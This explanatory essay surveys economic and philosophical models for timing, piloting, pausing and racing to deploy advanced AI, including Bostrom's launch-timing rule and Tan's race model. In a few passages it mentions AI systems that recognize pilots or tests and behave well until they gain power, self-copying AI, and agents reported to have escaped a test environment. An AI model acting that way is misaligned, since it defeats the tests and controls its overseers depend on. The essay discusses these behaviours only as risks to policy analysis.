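1. The firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't know. No rule can then beat the path the regulator would have chosen herself, so this is the best guarantee that any rule could offer.
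2. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. It does so only when its own information makes going slower worthwhile. Since the firm minds harm less than society does, news bad enough to slow the firm down is bad enough for society to want it slower too.

The running example illustrates the second part. Suppose L is 1,000, one period remains, and the firm bears only a tenth of the loss from a disaster. Society should refuse to deploy if the probability of danger is above about 0.5 percent, but the firm will refuse only if it is above about 4.8 percent. So whenever the firm refuses, that is also better for society. If the firm privately puts the danger at 3 percent, however, it will deploy as much as the cap allows, even though society would be better off if it didn't. This is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns the expected result given what the regulator knows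 and doesn't rule out every disaster.

The rule also needs no binding promise. Like the company that promised to stop after an alarm, a regulator may not follow her plan if it depends on a threat or reward that she will later prefer to drop. Under the speed limit, the cap on each date is what she would choose then, given the evidence she has, so she never has a reason to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, no other rule both has this property and offers the same guarantee.

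The theorem assumes a regulator who still wants what is best for society. If companies or voters press her to raise the cap too soon, her incentives change and the result no longer applies.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, "Robust Technology Regulation" (2024), dealt only with learning by doing. Its policy with the best guarantee charged the firm no extra tax for more research and development up to a hard quota. A single quota suits a world where only use provides information, because waiting at a given level reveals nothing. When time also brings evidence, a firm free to go straight to the quota may reach it before the evidence arrives, so the speed limit controls the pace as well as the total.

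The newer model has strict assumptions. The technology is either good or bad. The firm knows everything the regulator knows and is always more willing than society to take risks. The regulator can see how far the technology has spread and can enforce the cap. There is only one firm, so no rival can go first. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that where to set the limits and how to enforce them remain open questions.

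With hindsight, they also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature, since stronger systems had not done significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment. Under an adaptive limit, a regulator could have allowed the earlier growth and then, after the escape, tightened the limit on the next step.

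### When a pilot suits a catastrophic risk

A pilot is a limited first use whose purpose is to learn before going further. To see when it helps, take the running example at L = 1,000, and suppose that a dangerous technology does harm in proportion to its number of users. The decision maker gives it to 1 percent of people in the first period. If the pilot reveals the truth and she can contain the harm, she then deploys to everyone if the technology is safe and to nobody else if it is dangerous. This plan is worth

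0.98 × (0.05 + 5) − 0.02 × 10 ≈ 4.75.

That is almost as good as waiting for a perfect test, which is worth 4.9, and much better than waiting for the fallible one, which is worth 2.4. But the result depends on three conditions.

A pilot can reveal the danger only if the harm is visible at small scale. If the danger appears only at full scale, the pilot will find nothing, and a decision maker who takes the clean result as proof of safety will deploy to everyone. Her plan is then worth −15.05, which is worse than the −10.2 from deploying at once, because she takes the same risk for about half the benefit.

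The harm must also stay within the pilot. A faulty medical device injures the patients who have it, but an engineered virus or an AI system that can copy itself to other computers may spread beyond its first users. If the harm always spreads to everyone, the plan is again worth −15.05, even though the pilot reveals the danger perfectly.

Finally, the harm must appear before the decision to expand. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI in secondary schools, which might damage students' learning and be impossible to remove by the time anyone notices. Suppose the harm from a dangerous technology has a 20 percent chance of becoming visible in each year of a pilot. A one-year pilot would then miss 80 percent of dangerous technologies, and a seven-year pilot would still miss about a fifth. A pilot that finds no harm also has the same statistical limits as any other trial that finds none.

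Few real pilots meet these conditions perfectly. Let f be the chance that a dangerous technology does its full damage despite the pilot, either because the harm spreads or because nobody notices it in time. The plan is then worth about

4.75 − 19.8f.

The pilot is better than never deploying if f is below about 24 percent, and better than waiting for the fallible test if f is below about 12 percent. Small weaknesses can combine to leave the plan with little value. For example, if the harm spreads 10 percent of the time and the pilot misses 15 percent of the dangers that do not spread, the plan is worth only 0.1.

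The requirements become extreme when the possible loss is larger. At L = 1,000,000, a pilot on 1 percent of users has an expected loss of 200. Even if the pilot were small enough to make its own harm negligible, f would have to be below about 1 in 4,000.

Pilots are a good way to learn about many of the ordinary harms of AI, such as bad advice, buggy code and biased decisions, because these usually appear soon and don't spread beyond the people first affected. Pilots are much less suited to learning about loss of control over an AI system. A capable system may recognize that it is in a pilot and behave well until it has more power, and if it escapes, the small number of authorized users no longer limits the damage.

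Waiting does not solve this problem by itself, but people can use the time to improve laboratory tests or inspect a model's internal workings. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that people can make the technology safer in the meantime, for example through safety research or new laws. In an extension of their model, a bad technology can become a good one over time, but this happens more slowly the further the firm has scaled it up. Scaling up more slowly can then be worthwhile even if nobody learns more about the original danger.

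A test can also make a pilot much safer. Suppose the decision maker runs an immediate 90/10 test at L = 1,000 and starts the pilot only after a clean result. This plan is worth about 4.43 − 1.98f. False alarms reduce the benefit somewhat, but the risk of the pilot failing lowers the plan's value only a tenth as much, because the test stops nine in ten dangerous technologies before the pilot starts. Testing first is better than the pilot alone whenever f is above about 2 percent.

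## How long should the launch of advanced AI be delayed?

In the running example, someone who refuses to deploy the technology is safe, and someone who waits loses only a period's benefit. This may not be true of very capable AI. If it could cure diseases or prevent other disasters, people would go on dying during the delay. But waiting may also make the launch safer, because safety research continues. Philosophers and economists have used a few simple models to weigh these effects and calculate how many years to wait.

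### The basic timing rule

Suppose that a launch either goes well or kills everyone. Let p be the chance that it kills everyone, which falls as research advances, and let m be the background hazard, the chance per year of dying from something else first. The chance of surviving for t years and then having a safe launch is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p).

Each year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a proportion m. It raises the second by a proportion equal to the risk removed that year divided by the chance of a safe launch. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

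risk removed per year ÷ chance of a safe launch > background hazard.

Damon Binder set out this rule in 2021, and Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models the same trade-off in more detail. The rule is based only on the chance of reaching a safe launch, so it leaves out the value of the years before launch.

If research reduces the risk at a constant rate r, so that p = p₀e^(−rt), the best time to launch is when p has fallen to m ÷ (m + r). That takes

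(1/r) × ln[p₀(m + r) ÷ m]

years, or no time at all if the risk is already that low.

Suppose a launch today has a 50 percent chance of disaster, and the risk falls at a rate of 20 percent a year. Someone who can expect to live another 40 years has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. She should wait until the risk has fallen to 11 percent, which takes about 7.5 years. If the risk fell at only 2 percent a year, she should launch now, because a year's research would raise the chance of a safe launch by about 2 percent of its current value, which is less than her chance of dying in that year.

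Now suppose that only humanity's survival counts. The background hazard is then much lower, because it no longer includes individual deaths from causes such as heart disease. If that hazard is 1 in 1,000 a year and the risk falls at 20 percent a year, the rule gives a wait of about 23 years.

| Years until launch | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today reaches a safe launch | Chance that humanity does |
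|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 34% | 63% | 66% |
| 7.5 | 11% | 74% | 88% |
| 15 | 2.5% | 67% | 96% |
| 23 | 0.5% | 56% | 97% |
| 40 | 0.02% | 37% | 96% |

Waiting 23 years instead of 7.5 raises humanity's chance by 9 percentage points and lowers the living person's by 18. So two people who agree about every risk can still disagree by 15 years about the launch date. Humanity's long survival implies that the risk from natural hazards is at most about 1 in 67,000 a year. If those were the only hazards humanity faced, the wait would be 44 years.

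Slower research doesn't always justify a longer wait. At a background hazard of 1/40 and a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is longest, at a little over nine years, when the risk falls at 8 or 9 percent a year. The wait is shorter with faster research, because the risk gets low enough sooner, and with much slower research, because each year's progress is too small to make up for the deaths during that year.

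The best delay also depends on the starting risk. If that risk is 2 percent, as in the running example, a person acting for her own sake should launch at once unless research removes about 70 percent of the remaining risk each year. For humanity's sake, removing 5 percent a year is enough to justify waiting. If the risk starts at 99 percent and she expects it to fall at only 2 percent a year, she should wait 29 years for her own sake and about 150 for humanity's.

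### A 97 percent risk for a 1,400-year life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, so his 2026 paper on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, surprised many readers. In it, he compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could develop treatments that prevent most of these deaths.

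His simplest model is a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people now alive can expect another 40 years on average. With it, he assumes, everyone's yearly chance of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

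(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

The often-quoted 97 percent threshold comes from comparing launching now with never launching, not with launching in five years. It is also calculated without discounting, so a year of life in the 31st century is worth as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years, and 40 years are worth about 18, so the threshold drops to 44 percent.

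When Bostrom allows for a choice of date, he gets moderate delays. These are some of the results in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
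| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Unlike the basic rule, this model counts the years people live before the launch, but these make little difference compared with 1,400 years. In the earlier example, counting them lengthens the wait from 7.5 years to 7.7.

Discounting matters more when research is slow. If the starting risk is 50 percent and research removes 1 percent of the risk each year, a discount rate of 3 percent changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, launching now is best again. The case for launching early therefore depends heavily on how good one expects that life to be.

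Bostrom's constant death rate of 1/40 a year probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It implies that about 200 million of the 8 billion people now alive would die next year, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent. At that lower rate, the best wait increases from 7.5 years to 13. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is between 7.5 and 13 years.

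The best date also differs from person to person. By the basic rule, someone with 10 years left to live should want a wait of about 2 years, and someone with 60 years left a wait of about 9. Bostrom adds that the poor and the sick have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. He argues that the launch should generally come sooner if policy gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

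### Pausing after the system exists

In these models, people can launch at any time, but in reality nobody can launch a system before it exists. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time until developers can build the system and a pause between then and deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work.

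In one of his scenarios the system already exists. Research removes risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first three and a half months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or above.

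The basic rule shows roughly why. After 1.3 years, the two fast stages are over and progress slows to 5 percent a year, so waiting is worthwhile only if the remaining risk is above about 33 percent. A risk that started at 50 percent has fallen to about 26 percent by then, so it is time to launch. A risk that started at 80 percent is still at 42 percent, so it is worth waiting through the slower stage too.

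If people can also speed up development, doing so is often the best choice in Bostrom's model. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is 50 percent, and safety research removes 5 percent of that risk each year until the system arrives. The best plan would be to get the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

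That advice assumes that the burst of safety progress will happen, for which he offers reasons but no data. It also assumes that a finished system does no harm while it is kept in the laboratory. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were still in a test environment, so a system may become dangerous well before its launch.

### A rule that responds to tests

In the models so far, everyone knows the risk and how fast it falls. Bostrom also considers a model in which people don't know how dangerous the system is when they get it. The initial risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk, and the chance of failing equals the system's risk at that moment.

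Such a test is crude because a pass barely distinguishes a system with a 10 percent risk, which passes nine times in ten, from one with a 20 percent risk, which passes eight times in ten. But the test is good at identifying terrible systems. If it were run at the start, a single pass would lower the average risk from 50 percent to about 20 percent, and a failure would raise it to about 80 percent.

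After each result, the decision maker can launch or keep working. Bostrom solves the problem backwards, as one would a decision tree, to get a rule for whether to launch at each date given the record of passes and failures. In one scenario, a system that started with a 1 percent risk is launched after about five months on average, and one that started with a 99 percent risk after 5.6 years, even though nobody knew at the outset which system had which risk.

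Testing doesn't always make the launch later or safer. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because people no longer hold back safe systems for so long. Bostrom's measure of expected value rises in both, but only by 2 or 3 percent.

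The model assumes that a dangerous system fails tests in proportion to its danger. A dangerous system that recognizes tests and behaves well in them would pass every time, so the rule would allow the most dangerous systems to be launched early.

### Do future people count?

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which in his paper means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. If those interests count, extinction is far worse than the death of everyone alive, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, when future lives count, very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

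The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the omission infuriating. He writes that Bostrom can say he is only working out what one view implies, but that Bostrom is still responsible for publishing that half of the analysis first, when the other half may come too late. Haggstrom also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. He expects that an average person would not accept a 95 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030, or even a 1 percent risk, for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject that Bostrom's paper does not mention.

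Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar objections. One wrote that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality. Another pointed out that people care about things other than the length and quality of their own lives, such as the world not ending. Bostrom answered that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth about ethics, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and so is worth working out separately.

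That is a fair defence of the paper as analysis, but a much weaker one if somebody cites the 97 percent threshold as advice. In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected share of people the launch kills. On that reading, under the model, a launch would be acceptable even if it were certain to kill 97 percent of humanity, so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to that.

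Supporters of the person-affecting view can reply that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. But a decision-maker can also give weight to both views. In the earlier example, someone who cares equally about a living person's and humanity's chances of reaching a safe launch would wait about 11 years. This is closer to the best wait for the person, 7.5 years, than to the best for humanity, 23 years, because humanity's chance improves very little after the first decade while people keep dying.

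### How much is extra wealth worth?

Superintelligence might also make people rich, and economists have asked how much risk that would justify. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones studies a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best running time depends very strongly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

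Suppose that consumption grows by 10 percent a year while the AI runs, that the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, and that a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in it. The planner should stop running the AI when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from the 1 percent risk then equals the gain from the 10 percent growth.

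If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption (γ = 1), the planner should stop after 40 years. By then there is a 33 percent chance that humanity has died out, and if it has survived, people are 55 times as rich. If γ is 2, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk of extinction has reached 4.4 percent.

When γ is 2, utility has a ceiling. In this example, even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now, so no amount of money could justify a one-off extinction risk above one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough increase in wealth can justify almost any risk.

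Jones also finds that the planner should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra income does, at least while each year is as good as the last. If AI would double people's remaining life expectancy, those now alive could accept a risk of up to 50 percent even if it made them no richer. Bostrom arrives at such high thresholds because the benefits he counts are mostly extra years of life. A reader who doubts that AI will greatly extend life, but expects it to produce a lot of wealth, should accept much less risk than Bostrom does.

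### Risk that comes with time and risk that comes with progress

In the basic rule, a launch is a single event. If developers instead approach superintelligence through a series of increasingly strong models, each model may bring some danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's (2026) distinction between risk that accrues with time and risk that accrues with progress. An AI system already in use may cause a disaster on any given day, so its risk grows with time. The risk from training a stronger system with unknown properties depends on how much stronger it is than the last one, regardless of how long people wait before training it.

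Suppose that development takes ten steps with a 2 percent risk each, and that existing systems add a 1 percent risk every year. If the steps take ten years, the total risk is about 26 percent. If they take twenty, it is 33 percent, because the steps are as dangerous as before and people are exposed to existing systems for twice as long. Going slowly helps only if people use the extra time to make the steps or the systems safer. In the twenty-year case, halving the risk of every step to 1 percent would only bring the total back to 26 percent.

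In earlier work, Aschenbrenner made a related argument for speed. He suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", when it can build weapons capable of destroying humanity but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and so raise the chance of long-run survival, even if it increases the danger in the short run.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates what slowing down would do if safety research achieved nothing. A rule that leaves only a small share of computing power for improving AI would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because it lengthens the time people spend with dangerous models. An early one-year pause would lower the chance by 5 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and developers then pass through the most dangerous levels faster. The calculation assumes that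 moving faster does not make each step riskier. If it does, as critics of pauses fear, the benefit could disappear.

### Can a regulator limit both the danger and the delay?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed ways to slow down the leading American AI companies. Gan lists its four options:

- a temporary pause in improving the most capable models, with all computing power going to customers
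- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent
- a lag, for example of nine months, on the models that companies may use for their own AI research
- a cap on the risk of an existential catastrophe that each company may cause, for example 1 percent a month, with outside assessors judging the risk

Proposals like these are supposed to keep the danger below a limit and the delay short enough that a rival can't catch up. Gan asks when a regulator can do both.

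He takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, it would take 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The argument then has four steps:

1. Development can take at most 30 months, which is the original 18 plus a delay of 12.
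2. The ceiling is a hazard of about 5 percent a month for three companies together. With no safety research, the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times as high just by existing. Research must therefore halve the hazard almost six times.
3. If all computing power went to safety research, one halving would take 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2.
4. That fits into 30 months. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30), even 30 months of it is too little, and no plan can keep both promises.

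Gan also gives a plan that works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The companies stop improving AI for a year and put all their computing power into safety. After that year they have four times as much computing power, so they can repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. The 75 percent for full speed assumes normal productivity, so the gap between the two plans would be even wider at equal productivity. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

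Customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years. They would get nothing for the first two and a half years, and it is hard to imagine companies or voters accepting that. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, a milder plan would reduce the loss to 4.1 percent, also with a catastrophe risk of 8 percent.

All of these inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so Gan infers it from the group's guess that a regime of outside risk assessment would cut the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent. He treats that reduction as the effect of a one-year pause. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk are much lower, at 5 to 10 percent. A lower estimate would not change the 0.57 or the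 0.69, because he adjusts the ceiling to match, but it would make the sacrifice harder to justify.

A strict limit on danger can cause a very long delay. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, companies that slow down enough to stay under the limit fall 25 months behind schedule, or 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The limit alone also does little to ensure safety. A hazard of 5 percent a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed, although the hazard under Gan's plan stays far below the limit most of the time.

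### An early pause or a late one?

Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause that moves research computing power into safety works best at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. After about month 17 of the 18, even a short pause does harm, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains that could benefit from new knowledge.

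Much of the disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what people learn at the beginning no longer applies by then. The best pause in Gan's model then starts in month 9, though it reduces the risk by only 3 percentage points more than a pause at the start. The pause still comes well before the end because people in Gan's model can lose control of a system that is waiting to be launched, whereas in Bostrom's model the system can wait safely.

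An early pause seems safer when nobody knows which view is right. In Gan's scenarios, pausing too early loses a few percentage points at most, while pausing too late can make things worse. Bostrom objects on political grounds that if people pause early and nothing seems to come of it, they may refuse to pause again when it matters more.

### Could a temporary delay become permanent?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that slowing down could give safety research an extra year or two. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want a much longer delay and propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom thinks they would like to see superintelligence built eventually. Bostrom warns that a long delay, even one everybody intends to be temporary, might never end.

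Bostrom describes two ways the launch could be postponed forever. People may put off a frightening step each time its date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to get into the cold water in a minute. Or the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, with several decades left to live, so that waiting is in their own interest. By the time they grow old, others in the same position will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but a single dominant power or a strong international body might sustain it.

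The timing rule can account for the risk that the ban becomes permanent. Suppose this risk is 1 percent in each year of delay, and that a permanent ban is as bad as never reaching a safe launch. The risk then adds to the background hazard. The best wait falls from 23 years to about 11 if only humanity's survival counts, and from 7.5 years to 6 for a living person.

The possibility that a delay becomes permanent is a stronger argument against waiting when the launch is already fairly safe. At a starting risk of 50 percent, waiting 7.5 years raises a person's chance of reaching a safe launch from 50 to 74 percent, so the delay is worthwhile unless it has about a one in three chance of becoming permanent. At a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait is about three years and raises the chance only from 80 to 83 percent, a gain that a 3 percent chance of a permanent ban would cancel.

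Treating a permanent ban as equal to extinction overstates the case for a faster launch. People can still have good lives under a ban, and a later generation can repeal it, whereas extinction is irreversible.

How a delay comes about affects how likely it is to become permanent. According to Bostrom, a leading company that uses up its own head start can pause only until a competitor catches up, so its pause is unlikely to become permanent. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, especially if it grows out of a political movement against AI. A worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else, and enforcing it might require a dangerous concentration of power. He is more favourable to a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking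 that the biggest data centres are idle.

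## Is waiting still worth anything when a rival can go first?

In the running example so far, nobody else could deploy the technology, so someone who waited for research could still decide afterwards whether to deploy it. But companies and countries developing AI have rivals, and a rival may launch first.

Suppose that L is 300 and that research will reveal the truth within one period. Deploying now is worth 3.8 and waiting is worth 4.9. Now add a rival who has probability r of deploying the same technology during the wait. The rival then takes the whole benefit, but a disaster would harm both parties equally, so the one who waited has an expected loss of 0.02 × 300 = 6. Waiting is therefore worth

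(1 − r) × 4.9 − r × 6 = 4.9 − 10.9r.

If r is above about 10 percent, deploying first is better than waiting, because the research is less likely to produce an answer while the choice is still open. The technology is still as dangerous, and the research is still as informative.

| Loss L | Deploy first | Wait, and no rival moves | Wait, and a rival moves | Chance of a rival moving that justifies going first |
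|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.8 | 4.9 | −6 | 10% |
| 1,000 | −10.2 | 4.9 | −20 | 61% |
| 10,000 | −190.2 | 4.9 | −200 | 95% |

At L = 1,000, someone who thinks a rival has a 70 percent chance of moving should deploy, because she expects to lose 10.2 if she deploys and 12.5 if she waits.

### If both sides can wait

The rival faces the same choice, so r depends on what each side expects of the other. Suppose that two identical parties choose at the same moment. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first, which is worth (3.8 − 6) ÷ 2 = −1.1. If both wait and the technology is safe, each can use it and gets 5. One party's payoffs are then:

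| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 4.9 | −6 |
| She rushes | 3.8 | −1.1 |

Each side should wait if it expects the other to wait, and rush if it expects the other to rush. An agreement to wait can therefore work without any penalty for breaking it, as long as each side is fairly confident that the other will keep it. Rushing becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival rushes is above about 18 percent.

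Now suppose that only one of them can get the benefit, even if both wait, and that each has an equal chance. Waiting together is then worth only 2.45 to each, and each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both rush and lose a total of 2.2 when they could have gained 4.9 by waiting. An agreement to wait must now also divide the benefit or punish whoever breaks it. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common description of the AI race as one, and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger.

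### Preemption in option games

Economists call it preemption when someone moves early to stop a rival from moving first. In McDonald and Siegel's example, a firm with no rival should wait until a project is worth twice what it costs. If there are two firms and the first to invest takes the whole project, a firm that plans to invest at twice the cost can lose to one that invests at 1.9 times the cost. The first firm can then plan for 1.8, and so on, until both plan to invest as soon as the project is worth what it costs. If value and cost are equal today, the right to invest later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost to a single firm, but nothing to either of two competing firms.

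In 2002, the economist Steven Grenadier showed that competition among several firms can remove most of the value of waiting. Helen Weeds found an exception the same year. As Tan (2026) explains in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, rivals in Weeds's model may both wait if the value of the prize is volatile enough and the research uncertain enough. Weeds compares them to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint.

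Most option models of research have no rival. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) considers a single developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The developer can postpone the launch while sudden breakthroughs or backlashes change the technology's value. Waiting keeps its value because nobody else can launch first.

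### The suicide region

Tan adds a disaster that harms the winner and the loser equally. In the simplest version, the winner takes everything. Write π for the probability that the technology is safe, V for its benefit if it is, I for the cost of launching it and L for each party's loss in a disaster. The two positions are worth

leading: πV − (1 − π)L − I

following: −(1 − π)L.

In a race, somebody deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether one leads or follows, so it cancels, and the condition becomes V > I ÷ π. The severity of the disaster therefore has no effect on when they deploy.

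With π at 0.98 and a launch cost of 1, the model gives these thresholds:

| Loss L | Benefit at which a race leads to deployment | Benefit at which the deployer breaks even | Benefit at which the two together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 300 | 1.02 | 7.1 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 21.4 | 41.8 |

The technology in the running example brings a benefit of 10. With a loss of L = 1,000, it is in what Tan calls the suicide region, where a race makes a party deploy even though she expects to lose by it. A larger loss widens this region because it raises the break-even point without changing the racing threshold.

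Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that holds back its missiles can expect to survive, so the danger of a failed first strike counts only against striking. In the AI race he describes, holding back brings no safety because the rival deploys anyway.

### Why the loss cancels

The result depends heavily on that last assumption. Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. If that possibility is included, as in the first table, the loss cancels completely only when the rival is certain to move. If r is 95 percent, waiting is better for any loss above about 9,600.

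Tan discusses a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, whereas in his the race is under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate. Some governments may think this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. But Tan's assumption concerns what rivals expect of each other, which a treaty or an inspection could change.

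For the deployer to go ahead, a disaster must also harm her and her rival equally. At L = 10,000, if she would lose just 5 percent more than her rival in a disaster, her extra expected loss is 10, which is enough to stop her from deploying.

Beliefs about safety can have the opposite effect. Suppose one party thinks her own system is safer than her rival's. At L = 1,000, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of disaster adds 1 to the value of going first, which is enough to offset the whole launch cost. She would then deploy a technology with no benefit just to keep her rival from deploying one she thinks is more dangerous. Tan calls this the saviour's trap. If both parties overrate the safety of their own systems, those who most fear a disaster have the strongest incentive to race.

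The racing threshold also depends on whether the winner takes all the benefit. If the loser gets a share S, the threshold becomes I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π). A quarter share for the loser doubles the threshold, and with an equal split nobody wants to pay to go first.

Tan presents the model as an extension of real options theory, but volatility does not appear in any of its thresholds, and he does not price the option to wait, leaving that to later work. The model is more useful for explaining why people might race than for measuring how much value they lose by racing.

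*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms may race when reaching AGI has negative expected value, but in its model they do so only above a critical market size. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Merging firms or regulating their resources can therefore help in some circumstances.

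### Early disasters and liability

Tan argues that a smaller AI disaster, or "warning shot," would not by itself frighten developers into cooperating, though many people expect it to. If an accident convinced everyone that L is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the racing threshold would stay at 1.02. Even if the accident also raised the probability of danger from 2 to 17 percent, the threshold would rise only to 1.2. Developers who think they are safer than their rivals might even speed up.

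An accident could still matter if it changed what rivals expect of each other, which the model holds fixed. Within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped, Dario Amodei called for slower development and the heads of several competing companies voiced support. They may not follow through, but a company that hears its rivals say this has some reason to lower its estimate of r. Tan allows that an accident could help if it led governments to change the payoffs.

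Tan mainly proposes making the deployer liable for a loss that her rival does not share. A charge of 2L (2,000 when L = 1,000), payable if the technology proves unsafe, makes her count the harm to both parties and raises the racing threshold to the point where they break even together. Tan admits that no company or government could post twice the loss from a global catastrophe, and that nobody could collect the money after an extinction. He therefore suggests having developers post collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows.

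The collateral can be much smaller than his formula implies. The formula assumes that the deployer pays only in the 2 percent of cases where the technology is dangerous, but she would lose the collateral every time she deployed without a certificate. A certain loss of 40 has the same effect on her decision as a 2 percent chance of losing 2,000. But the calculation counts only the two racers, and if a hundred parties were equally exposed, the collateral would have to be 2,000. The scheme also needs a reliable certificate and an authority that both racers obey, which is hard to arrange when the racers are countries.

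Tan would combine liability with a "windfall clause", an agreement to share the gains from AI. By itself, the clause would have to give the loser about 49 percent of the benefit at L = 1,000. Even partial sharing would make coming second less frightening, so a smaller liability would be enough.

### Does it help to know what a rival is doing?

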